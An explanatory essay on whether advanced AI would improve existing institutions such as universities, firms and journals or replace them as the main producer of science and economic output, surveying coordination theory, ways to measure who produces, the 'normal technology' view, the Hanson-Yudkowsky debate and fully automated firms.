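# Whether advanced AI would improve existing institutions or replace them as the main producer of science and economic output

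## What would it mean for AI to replace institutions and not merely improve them?

Universities, journals, firms, markets and governments organize nearly all of the world's research and production. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the work inside them, from writing software to proving theorems, and economists and AI researchers disagree about where this leads. One possible outcome is enhancement, in which AI raises the output of existing institutions, while people and those institutions remain the main producers. The other is replacement, in which AI systems, rather than existing institutions, produce most scientific and economic output. The two are easy to confuse because a university that hands most of its laboratory work to AI but keeps its name, grants and buildings could be an example of either.

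### What institutions do

An institution is a lasting organization or set of rules that coordinates people, such as a university, a firm, a ministry, a market or peer review. This definition is a little wider than the usual one in economics. In *Institutions* (1991), the economist Douglass North described institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with each other, both formal (laws, property rights) and informal (customs, codes of conduct). In a Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), North compared these constraints to the rules of a game and called organizations such as firms and universities the players. The distinction matters here because AI could replace the organizations but keep the rules, or the reverse.

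Before a new drug target appears in a journal, a funding agency decides that the disease matters and picks one laboratory's proposal over another's. The laboratory head divides the work among students and technicians, and other researchers in the field review the paper. The authors get the credit, or the blame if the data turn out to be fabricated. A firm needs the same things done, but by other means. Prices and managers' decisions determine what gets made, investors supply the money, auditors and customers check the result, and courts deal with the failures. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe science as an implicit economy. Researchers compete for funding, laboratory access and talent, they work for reputation and credit for being first, and peer review and tenure help decide who gets what.

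Coordination is expensive. North cited an estimate that 45% of US gross national product in 1970 went to the "transaction sector", the part of the economy that arranges, measures and enforces exchanges. A technology that took over coordination would therefore affect far more of the economy than office overhead.

### Agents, AGI and compute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and making choices. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of telling a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system would have to make the plan and the deals itself.

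Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, though definitions vary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, require true AGI to show the equivalent of human judgment, by which they mean roughly the ability to tell which facts and possibilities matter, practically and morally. They expect judgment to remain hard for AI over about the next ten years, and much of their case that AI will assist scientists rather than supplant them depends on this assumption.

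Compute is the computing capacity for training and running AI systems. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute limits how many agents can work at once. Training another chemist takes years, but a laboratory that wants another copy of an agent needs only enough compute to run it.

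### Three changes that go by one name

AI can replace the people inside an institution without replacing the institution, though the two are sometimes confused. Suppose an insurer gives all its claims work to AI agents. The company keeps its license, its customers and its regulator, and it still decides which risks to cover. This case falls between the definitions of enhancement and replacement, because people no longer do most of the producing but an existing institution still organizes the output. Many real cases may fall there too.

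In another kind of change, a new institution, also owned by people, displaces an old one. For example, an AI company might produce the theorems that mathematics departments used to produce. The company has shareholders, managers, payroll and lawyers, so it is as much an institution as the university is. Such turnover long predates AI. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats AI as part of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new firms and forms of organization keep pushing out older ones. A university losing work to an AI company is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that AI is replacing institutions. One would also have to know whether the company's researchers or its AI systems did the work.

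The deepest change would be to how work is coordinated. The theory of coordination starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could contract with each other in markets. He answered that using markets has costs, because someone has to discover prices and negotiate and enforce contracts. A firm forms where a manager's instruction costs less than a contract. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) adds software agents, automated compliance systems and platform rules to the older coordination tools of price, contract and hierarchy.

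*Structural Dissolution* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes an extreme form of replacement. In its account, an AI system learns to give the instructions, inspect the quality and allocate the resources. The firm survives as a legal entity with buildings and employees, but the AI system coordinates them and the firm becomes its data supplier. This is a theoretical working paper with one illustrative case and no measurements, so it is best read as a position. Its argument also requires the cost of coordination to stop mattering, yet *The Agentic Economy* lists costs that come with the new instruments, including model error, gaps in audit trails and the burden of human override. If those costs are large, Coase's comparison between coordinating inside a firm and through the market still applies, and firms still have a reason to exist.

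The case is more concrete for science, because its existing rules rest on facts about people. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) identifies several: writing a paper used to take enough effort to keep submissions in line with the number of willing reviewers, researchers had lasting identities and reputations to protect, and reviewers brought partly independent expertise. Agents can write papers far faster than people, and an operator can copy or replace an agent. Agents built on the same underlying model may also make the same mistakes, so approving reviews from five such agents may provide little more evidence than one.

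Törnberg proposes MoltJournal, a journal that agents use directly through software. An agent's operator earns credits through adequate reviewing and spends them on submissions. Reviewers judge a finding's soundness and importance separately, and a public log records the decisions. Tomašev and colleagues propose a broader economy in which agents and human scientists negotiate over laboratory time, data and credit. They reason that ideas are becoming almost effortless to produce while physical experiments are not, so the hard problem will be deciding which ideas to test. Both proposals are only designs so far, and Törnberg, who runs MoltJournal, presents it as an illustration. Both also keep people in charge of some things. Törnberg holds human or organizational operators accountable for their agents and leaves research priorities to human authority. Software could therefore take over coordination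 while people still decide what it is for.

### Four tests of who the main producer is

No standard statistic measures whether people or AI are the main producers of anything. The four tests that follow are rough, and each has a flaw.

One test is the **share of tasks** that AI does out of all those that go into the output. This is the easiest test to run and probably the most misleading, because tasks have no natural unit and some matter much more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Successive AI coding tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180%, while the number of projects rose by only 50%. The estimate of how much AI raised output therefore depends heavily on which unit is counted.

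**Share of income.** If AI did most of the producing, one might expect most of the income to go to whoever owns it. That would lower the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put a similar measure, workers' compensation as a share of output in businesses outside farming, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Daily Sabah reported in *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) that the share has been falling for decades, partly because unions weakened and factory jobs moved overseas, so AI does not explain the whole fall.

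The income test also has deeper problems. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that AI does the work of labor but is owned like machinery, so the income it generates is counted as someone's profit or as the wages of engineers at an AI company. Scarce work also tends to earn more than plentiful work, so a small human contribution can earn most of the income. And much scientific output, such as a proof that nobody pays for, is never sold, so income doesn't measure it.

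The **removal test** compares how far output falls when the AI systems are taken away with how far it falls when the people are taken away instead. This gets closer to what "producer" ought to mean, and occasionally the first half happens in practice, as when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of Italian developers fell by 6.4% relative to developers elsewhere. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied the same ban and found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones did more and better work without ChatGPT. These results are weak evidence about current systems because they concern the AI of 2023, but they show how much the answer can depend on which people are measured.

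The answer also depends on the time scale. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) built a registry of 5,868 outages at AI providers and matched it to the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of its normal level. It was still that low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading throughout. Losing AI services for eight hours therefore disrupted the writing of new software but not trading. No outage lasts long enough to show the effect of a year without them.

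The test may also be getting harder to run deliberately. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 57 experienced software developers to submit their planned tasks, then barred AI from a random subset of those tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR concluded that its measured speedups were probably too low because the sample lacked the tasks where AI helps most.

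Even a perfect removal test would identify only what production requires, and many necessary things are not producers in any interesting sense. A laboratory stops without electricity, but nobody lists the power company among the main producers of biological research.

**Who sets the direction.** One test is who decides which question to study or which product to make, and who can change or stop the work. It shows whose purposes the work serves, which the other three tests can miss. But setting direction isn't enough to make someone the producer. A research council sets direction for thousands of scientists without making their discoveries. Those with formal authority can also have little part in setting the direction, as when a committee approves whatever ranking an AI system gives it.

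### A research group with ten steps

An imaginary research group's work has ten necessary steps: choosing the question, reading the literature, proposing an explanation, designing an experiment, programming the robots, running them, cleaning the data, analyzing the data, writing the paper and checking it. Two scientists choose the question, and AI agents do the other nine steps.

By share of tasks, AI does 90% of the work. The income test could give either answer, depending on what the AI provider charges. If the scientists' salaries total $400,000 a year and the AI bill is $100,000, people receive 80% of the money for 10% of the tasks. If the provider raises its price sixteenfold, people receive 20% for the same work.

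Removal gives a stranger answer. Take away the agents and no paper appears; take away the scientists and no paper appears either. Agrawal and colleagues have a simple model of scientific productivity that shows why. They write it as a product of four terms,

$$\omega = \alpha \cdot \beta \cdot \gamma \cdot \delta,$$

where the terms stand for productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying out the tests. If any one of them is zero, so is the product, whoever was responsible for that stage. Each side of the imaginary group therefore accounts for 100% of the output, which makes 200%, and so the results of a removal test cannot be shares of anything.

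Allowing time to adjust partly breaks the tie. If the agents were removed, the scientists could hire staff within a year and do the nine steps by hand, as such groups used to. If the agents had made the group five times as productive, the lasting loss of output would be 80%. The lasting loss from removing the scientists would depend on how well the agents choose questions on their own, which the group can't know while the scientists do all the choosing.

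People clearly still direct the work, because they choose the question. If the agents chose it instead and the two scientists only loaded samples into the robots, AI would still do 90% of the tasks, and removing either side would still stop the work that day. The salaries could stay the same. But the scientists would be working on the agents' project, and it would be odd to call that enhancement. Either version of the group could still belong to a university, rely on grants and publish in journals, so neither would replace the institutions around it.

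### The cases in between

Several published scales divide up this middle ground. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels, L0 to L4, and tracks separately who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has authority to validate the results. At L2, AI does substantial research work, but people verify and accept it. The imaginary group does not fit L2 because its agents do their own checking.

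*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system runs and interprets experiments within a question that people have fixed. The group whose scientists choose the questions belongs roughly at this level. At level 4, people set only broad goals, resources, ethical limits and points of review, and the system comes up with its own subsidiary questions. At level 5, it finds the important problems itself and nobody intervenes in the discovery process. King separates autonomy from merit, since a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial work. A fully autonomous system would not be a main producer of science if nobody needed its results.

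OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI capabilities, as Hadfield and Koh report it, is the one that explicitly includes organizations. Stage 3 is agents that can act for a user over several days, and stage 5 is AI that can function as a whole organization.

These scales all grade a system or a workflow, whereas enhancement and replacement describe a whole society's output. Fields, and functions within a field, can stay at different levels for a long time. Credit and blame may well be the last to pass from people to AI. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers list what AI contributed and that standards specify which person must verify each contribution, so that people remain accountable. Under that rule, agents could do all ten steps in every laboratory at a university, and a person would still have to answer for each paper.

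## Why might existing institutions remain the main producers?

A rule that holds a person responsible for every paper would slow AI's takeover of research without making any AI system less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there are many such limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, with people and organizations in control throughout. This prediction is less modest than the word "normal" suggests. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they place their expectations about AI's effect on jobs toward the aggressive end of what economists predict.

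They also mean the phrase as advice. Institutions may stay in charge partly because people insist on it, so the forecast's accuracy depends in part on whether people take the advice.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

The essay distinguishes invention, innovation and adoption, which news about AI tends to conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is building products with those methods. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Over time, adoption adds up to diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, including the reorganization of work that this requires. In an example from Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the LLM is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, which Narayanan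 calls adaptation, software becomes extremely personalized, presumably because people have programs made for them instead of buying the same ones as everyone else.

Each stage of developing and adopting AI takes a different amount of time. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a product takes longer because customers need it to work nearly every time. Users then have to learn when to trust it. Firms and governments change even more slowly, because a new procedure often needs the agreement of many parties, any of which can delay it. Air traffic control, an example in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious, and a better AI model would not change that.

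Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can injure people. The original essay describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in development, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Tests on past data did not reveal the problem, so a careful hospital has to try such a tool on its own wards, which takes time however good the next model is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what AI can technically do.

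Even successful adoption of AI can produce smaller gains than expected. According to the guide, earlier software has already sped up many of the easy steps, and the remaining bottlenecks are often due to regulation. Competition can also use up the gains, especially in law and research. If every laboratory writes twice as many grant applications, the funding agency has twice as much to read but no more money to give out.

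Narayanan and Kapoor's case for continued human control depends on a distinction between capability and power. A very capable system may still have little power if people restrict which accounts, machines and data it can reach. The means of control are audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs, which engineers already use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think controlling AI requires a scientific breakthrough. They expect it to become a growing share of people's work, roughly as operating a crane replaced lifting. The comparison with electricity supports their case least on this point, because electric motors don't make choices that people have to supervise.

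Radiology so far fits the view that existing institutions will remain the main producers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. *Prospect* (2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is an example of AI improving one department of one institution, and it doesn't show how much of the scan reading the radiologists still do themselves.

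### Forty years in the factories

*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of American factories as its central precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and electric motors were on sale that decade, but the large gains in factory productivity did not come until the 1920s.

The delay came from how steam-powered factories worked. One engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts that ran through the building. *What Will the "Electrification" of AI Look Like?* explains that the machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. When owners switched to electricity, most of them replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else where it was. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* dates this phase from the mid-1890s to just before the 1920s. Factories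 were paying for new equipment on top of the old without producing much more, so the new technology could make a business look less efficient on paper.

The gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made the production line practical. But this required new buildings, new training and different jobs, and firms had to find out by trial and error what worked. It took until 1925 for more than half of US households and factories to have electricity.

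Steam had taken even longer. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt's patent. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

A university that uses AI to write the same grant applications faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. To get bigger gains, the university would have to turn itself into a different kind of institution.

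Electrification may not be a reliable precedent for AI. The economist Paul Krugman, in a 2026 primer on the history of productivity, considers it a good choice of precedent but gives equal weight to two other episodes. These are the great boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. The historian Adam Tooze raises a more general doubt. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. Electrification is not one of his examples, but it fits the pattern, since it ended with richer factory owners and better-paid workers.

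The factories show how long a useful technology may take to pay off, but not who will do the work afterwards, because in 1925 only people could run an electric factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

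*Technology and Social Change* (Krugman, 2026) suggested that AI may be the most rapidly adopted major new technology in history, at a time when ChatGPT was less than four years old. To use electricity, a factory had to buy motors and wait for a power line, whereas an office worker needs only a web browser to use AI. If electrification was slow mostly because it required wires and machinery, it is of little use as a precedent for AI adoption.

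Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that deployment is not diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The essay also cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment removes one of the old delays and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It also forces people to keep deciding whether to use AI for each new purpose, which may be why the change feels so abrupt.

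These figures are from 2024 and 2025, which is a long time ago for AI, and heavier use since then could have made them outdated. Even so, a firm whose staff use AI all day may still be organized as it was before.

The reply doesn't really answer one version of the speed objection, which is that AI could shorten the very reorganization that is supposed to hold it back. Much of the forty years was spent working out how to redesign factories, and electric motors couldn't help with that. AI can draft new procedures, rewrite old software and help train staff, so electrification is probably a better guide to the order of events than to how long they will take. AI can do less about a union that objects or a legislature that hasn't voted, so the delay might shrink a great deal in some industries and hardly at all in others.

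*AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the economist Charles Jones, describes a range of outcomes for the next 25 to 30 years, from "normal technology" to a large acceleration of growth. Jones expects an outcome between the two because of weak links, which are essential tasks that limit total output no matter how well the other tasks are done.

### A producer that does not wait

Diffusion theory describes how a technology spreads through existing organizations. An AI company could skip that process by doing the work itself, without waiting for a university to change its procedures. In early 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems.

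The electrification of factories gives this objection some support. An owner with a building full of shafts and belts had a reason to keep them, but a new firm could build a plant designed for electricity from the start. Those new firms still had to hire people, so some firms staffed by people replaced others, whereas a firm staffed by AI agents would not need to hire people.

Something like this has already happened in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results, and no mathematics department had to reorganize first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discussing them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), knew of no direct practical use for any of them, as one would expect if invention runs ahead of application. Checking can also lag behind invention. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI withheld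 a 1,147-page proof about a theory in particle physics while a committee of five physicists satisfied itself that it was correct.

Aaronson is sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some of them practical, but he adds that people might be happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. The objection therefore depends on whether people must understand a result before anyone can use it. If they must, many new results make existing institutions more necessary, but if AI can take a result from proof to product, people no longer have to carry out the slow stages.

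Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a company made up entirely of AI agents discovered a drug, it would still need patients for its trials, a regulator's approval and hospitals willing to buy the drug. This argument is persuasive for drugs but less so for software or mathematics, where there may be no patient or regulator and the customer may be another AI system.

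The economist Diane Coyle points to demand as another limit. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she writes that most economic studies of AI examine how much more it will allow people to produce, and few examine what the extra production will be for. Growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants, so a new producer has to make something that people want. This gives people a role as customers rather than producers, much as film audiences decide which films succeed without making them.

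Narayanan's position has moved a little. The 2025 guide said that the framework would apply even if AI began to improve itself, and acknowledged only in a footnote that the thesis might be wrong and was more likely to be wrong in that event. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan presented the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The caveat had moved from a footnote to the first of the talk's three main claims. The second claim was that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan thinks AI will amplify what people can do, and advised the audience to spend the next few years building skills that complement it.

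A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The finding applied to the systems of that summer and could go out of date quickly.

Some critics consider the argument about speed irrelevant. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura reduces the dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it will, then AI could also do the control work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into. They had offered a partial reply in 2025, arguing that human ability is not fixed by biology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against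 their own interests.

Those predictions are testable, but they would not settle who the main producer is. An AI system that forecasts only as well as a good team, at a hundredth of the cost, would get most of the work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that the view behind these predictions seems to allow for AI that comes close to AGI over a few decades and can substitute for people in much of what they do. That would still be replacement, or close to it, but it would happen more slowly.

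### Institutions as summaries of a complicated world

Narayanan and Kapoor treat institutions mainly as something AI has to get through. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, start from what institutions do, and conclude that AI is the same general kind of technology as institutions are. Their essay *AI as Social Technology* (2026) builds on the work of Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and early AI. Simon argued that the world is far too complicated for any one mind. People can't find the best possible choice, so they settle for one that is good enough, and they build institutions that divide up the work of gathering information and paying attention.

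An institution has to discard most of the information available to it. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the term "coarse-graining" for a simplified picture that keeps the important features of something and drops the rest. For example, macaques exchange signals of submission, so each animal knows roughly who would beat whom without remembering every fight. Human societies need simplified pictures that work for millions of strangers. A price condenses everything that went into making a product into one number, and a census turns a population into categories that officials can use.

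These simplifications help some people and hurt others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Trade grew, and honest traders benefited. But the owners of the grain elevators could blend good grain with poor until the mixture barely qualified for a better grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers knew something was wrong but had trouble explaining what, because the rule looked purely technical.

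Farrell and Shalizi describe an LLM as a coarse summary of an enormous body of human writing, which people can use by typing an ordinary sentence. They therefore class it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a new way to process information about a society too large for anyone to see whole. Like those institutions, an LLM does worse in rare cases, because training a statistical model to do well on average comes at the expense of those cases, and its output may not show when a case is rare.

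Farrell and Shalizi also argue against wholesale replacement on the grounds that large organizations pursue aims that have no common measure, and that more computing power does not supply one. A US jobs program of the 1930s, for instance, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". People at every level of an organization settle such questions by adjusting to each other, and often revise the aims as they go.

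From this they firmly conclude that AI, including any plausible AGI that descends from current technology, cannot replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. They tentatively expect bureaucracies equipped with LLMs to be harder to control than either critics fear or supporters hope, with stranger conflicts, since citizens may have as much trouble as the farmers did in saying how a system has hurt them. They leave open when AI will make up for the blind spots of older institutions, when it will add to them, and who will gain power. They say they are not trying to predict the future.

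The firm conclusion is harder to accept than the rest. Human officials also lose information and handle strange cases badly, so these faults in AI can't show which of the two will do the work. It also isn't obvious that only people can adjust to each other, since the economy of AI agents and scientists that Tomašev and colleagues propose would work by negotiation. Farrell and Shalizi reply that one can ask an LLM to balance competing aims, but there is no general way to measure how well it did, and so no reliable way to improve it. That is a good reason for people to want the last word on political choices, but a weaker one for a firm, which can at least look at its profits.

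Events since May 2026 have also weakened the argument about rare cases. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that such models can handle anything genuinely new, but within five months OpenAI had released its 372 papers, in which Aaronson found clever new ideas. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a formal proof but has no comparable way to check a decision on a benefits claim that fits no category.

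Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that earlier "social technologies" such as markets, bureaucracies and democracies absorbed older and more intimate forms of social organization. If LLMs are also a social technology, they could do the same to existing institutions.

### Growth from a whole economy

In late 2008, years before LLMs existed, the economist Robin Hanson gave a different reason to doubt that an AI system could outgrow existing institutions. He was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in an exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it outpaces the rest of the world. Both took advanced AI seriously, but they disagreed above all about whether such growth could happen inside a single system.

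Hanson thought the transition to advanced AI would look more like the Industrial Revolution. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander summarizes Hanson's view that many people invent and improve many things over decades, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. No workshop, firm or country makes more than a small part of what it uses. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson noted that people who imagine the future keep picturing self-sufficient units, even though economies have long been growing more dependent on trade.

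If improvements arise in proportion to research effort, a project that has 1% of the world's effort and exchanges nothing with anyone will find 1% of the improvements, while everyone else pools the other 99%. To keep pace, the project would have to be 99 times as productive per unit of effort as everyone else.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a secretive laboratory learns nothing from outside. It can still read what others publish and combine their improvements with its own. This gives it an edge, though it still has to buy chips and electricity from the economy it is supposed to outpace.

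Hanson's historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to help itself build better tools. The team was years ahead of its time but never came close to outgrowing anyone. In a post called *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not improved the engineers' brains, which did most of the work, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Hanson replied that no single insight about a mind's design was likely to matter that much, because useful intelligence consists largely of many separately acquired pieces of knowledge. The two debated again, live, in June 2011, and Hanson was still unpersuaded when he wrote about the question in 2014, according to LessWrong's page on the debate.

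The development of LLMs partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. LLMs learned from the writing of millions of people, which fits Hanson's view that a capable mind needs a great deal of content from elsewhere. But a handful of companies build the best ones and now use AI to develop the next ones, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

Even if Hanson is right, the argument gives more reason to expect markets and trade to survive than to expect people to keep doing the work. Hanson expected human-level AI to arrive first as emulations, working copies of human brains run on computers, and thought that an economy of them could grow far faster than today's. Firms, property and prices would survive in such an economy, but biological humans would do almost none of the work.

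## Why might AI systems become the main producers instead?

An economy of brain emulations could outgrow today's economy mainly because companies could copy the emulations. They could also copy any other AI system able to do a researcher's or a manager's job, so the case for replacement doesn't depend on Hanson's guess about brain emulation.

The case is older than modern AI. I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician, imagined a machine that people could educate, teach about its own construction and then ask to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, with giant strides in medicine every month, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In the best-known version of the idea, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it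 could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The fact that nobody did doesn't refute his argument, but his argument also leaves out everything a machine needs besides intelligence, such as factories, experiments and money.

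Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a narrower claim in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He considers AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or many, and calls it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Even systems only as good as people at research could find cheaper ways to make more such systems, which would produce more ideas, and so on. This feedback loop doesn't happen today because innovation still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly.

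In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory staff. The hardware used to train the model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he said it might be one to two years away. Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason to discount the forecast a little, though the essay is unusually specific about what would slow such a country down.

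### From copying to competition

Training a leading AI model costs billions of dollars, but running another copy costs only the compute it uses. A company can spread the training cost over thousands of copies, so it can afford to train the model in far more fields than any person could study. Compute limits the number of copies, but the supply has been growing fast. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022.

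Copies of an AI system could also share what they learn. If developers could add one copy's experience to the model that every copy runs on, an experiment that failed in one laboratory wouldn't have to be repeated in the others. People can't transfer skills this directly, so each generation of surgeons spends years learning what the last one knew.

AI systems could also work faster and for longer hours than people. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI system that ran at ten times human speed and never stopped would do 42 weeks of human work in one.

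These advantages make the remaining human steps look slow. Suppose that each of the ten steps in the imaginary research group takes a person one week, and that AI agents do nine of them 50 times faster. A project that used to take ten weeks now takes $1 + 9/50 = 1.18$ weeks, and the scientists' single step, choosing the question, accounts for 85% of that time. Making the nine steps faster still would hardly help. Handing over the tenth would cut the total to 0.2 weeks, almost six times faster again. (Growth models work out the same effect for whole economies.)

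Suppose that two such groups compete, and only one hands the last step to AI. That group completes almost six times as many projects as its rival. The rival can stay ahead only if its scientists choose questions so well that one of their projects is worth six of the others. If they don't, funders and customers will gradually move to the faster group. People can be removed from science this way as each laboratory gets rid of its own bottleneck, without anyone deciding to remove them. Together, these decisions could leave people with less influence as well as less work.

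New organizations built around AI could skip the slow adaptation of the old ones, and may not have to compete with them. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky points out that automation could be extreme in a few activities and absent elsewhere. His examples are making computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that would build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. If AI systems could improve and build all of these without people, they would have a fast-growing economy of their own. Hospitals, schools and ministries could carry on much as before, with no loss of customers, and still become a tiny share of world output.

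### A company with no people in it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combined most of these mechanisms in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes AGI already exists. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs would work.

Patel imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai knows the company mostly through filtered reports and meetings, and can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of the AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and answer every customer's message. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw and keep sending out new, specialized ones. Patel expects such a firm to have almost no internal miscommunication and to avoid the principal-agent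 problem, in which employees pursue their own interests rather than the company's.

The firm would also spend its money differently. Copying a top AI engineer would cost almost nothing, so the firm would spend the most on jobs where more thinking keeps improving the results. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for the central model alone. Before Google bought a competitor, the model could simulate several years of reactions from the market and regulators, then compare a thousand alternatives.

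In discussing how firms evolve, Patel takes up the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they share. Markets already select among firms, but a good firm today can't pass on much of what makes it good. An AI firm would consist of software, so its owners could copy a successful firm, set each copy to work in a different industry and give more capital to the ones that did well.

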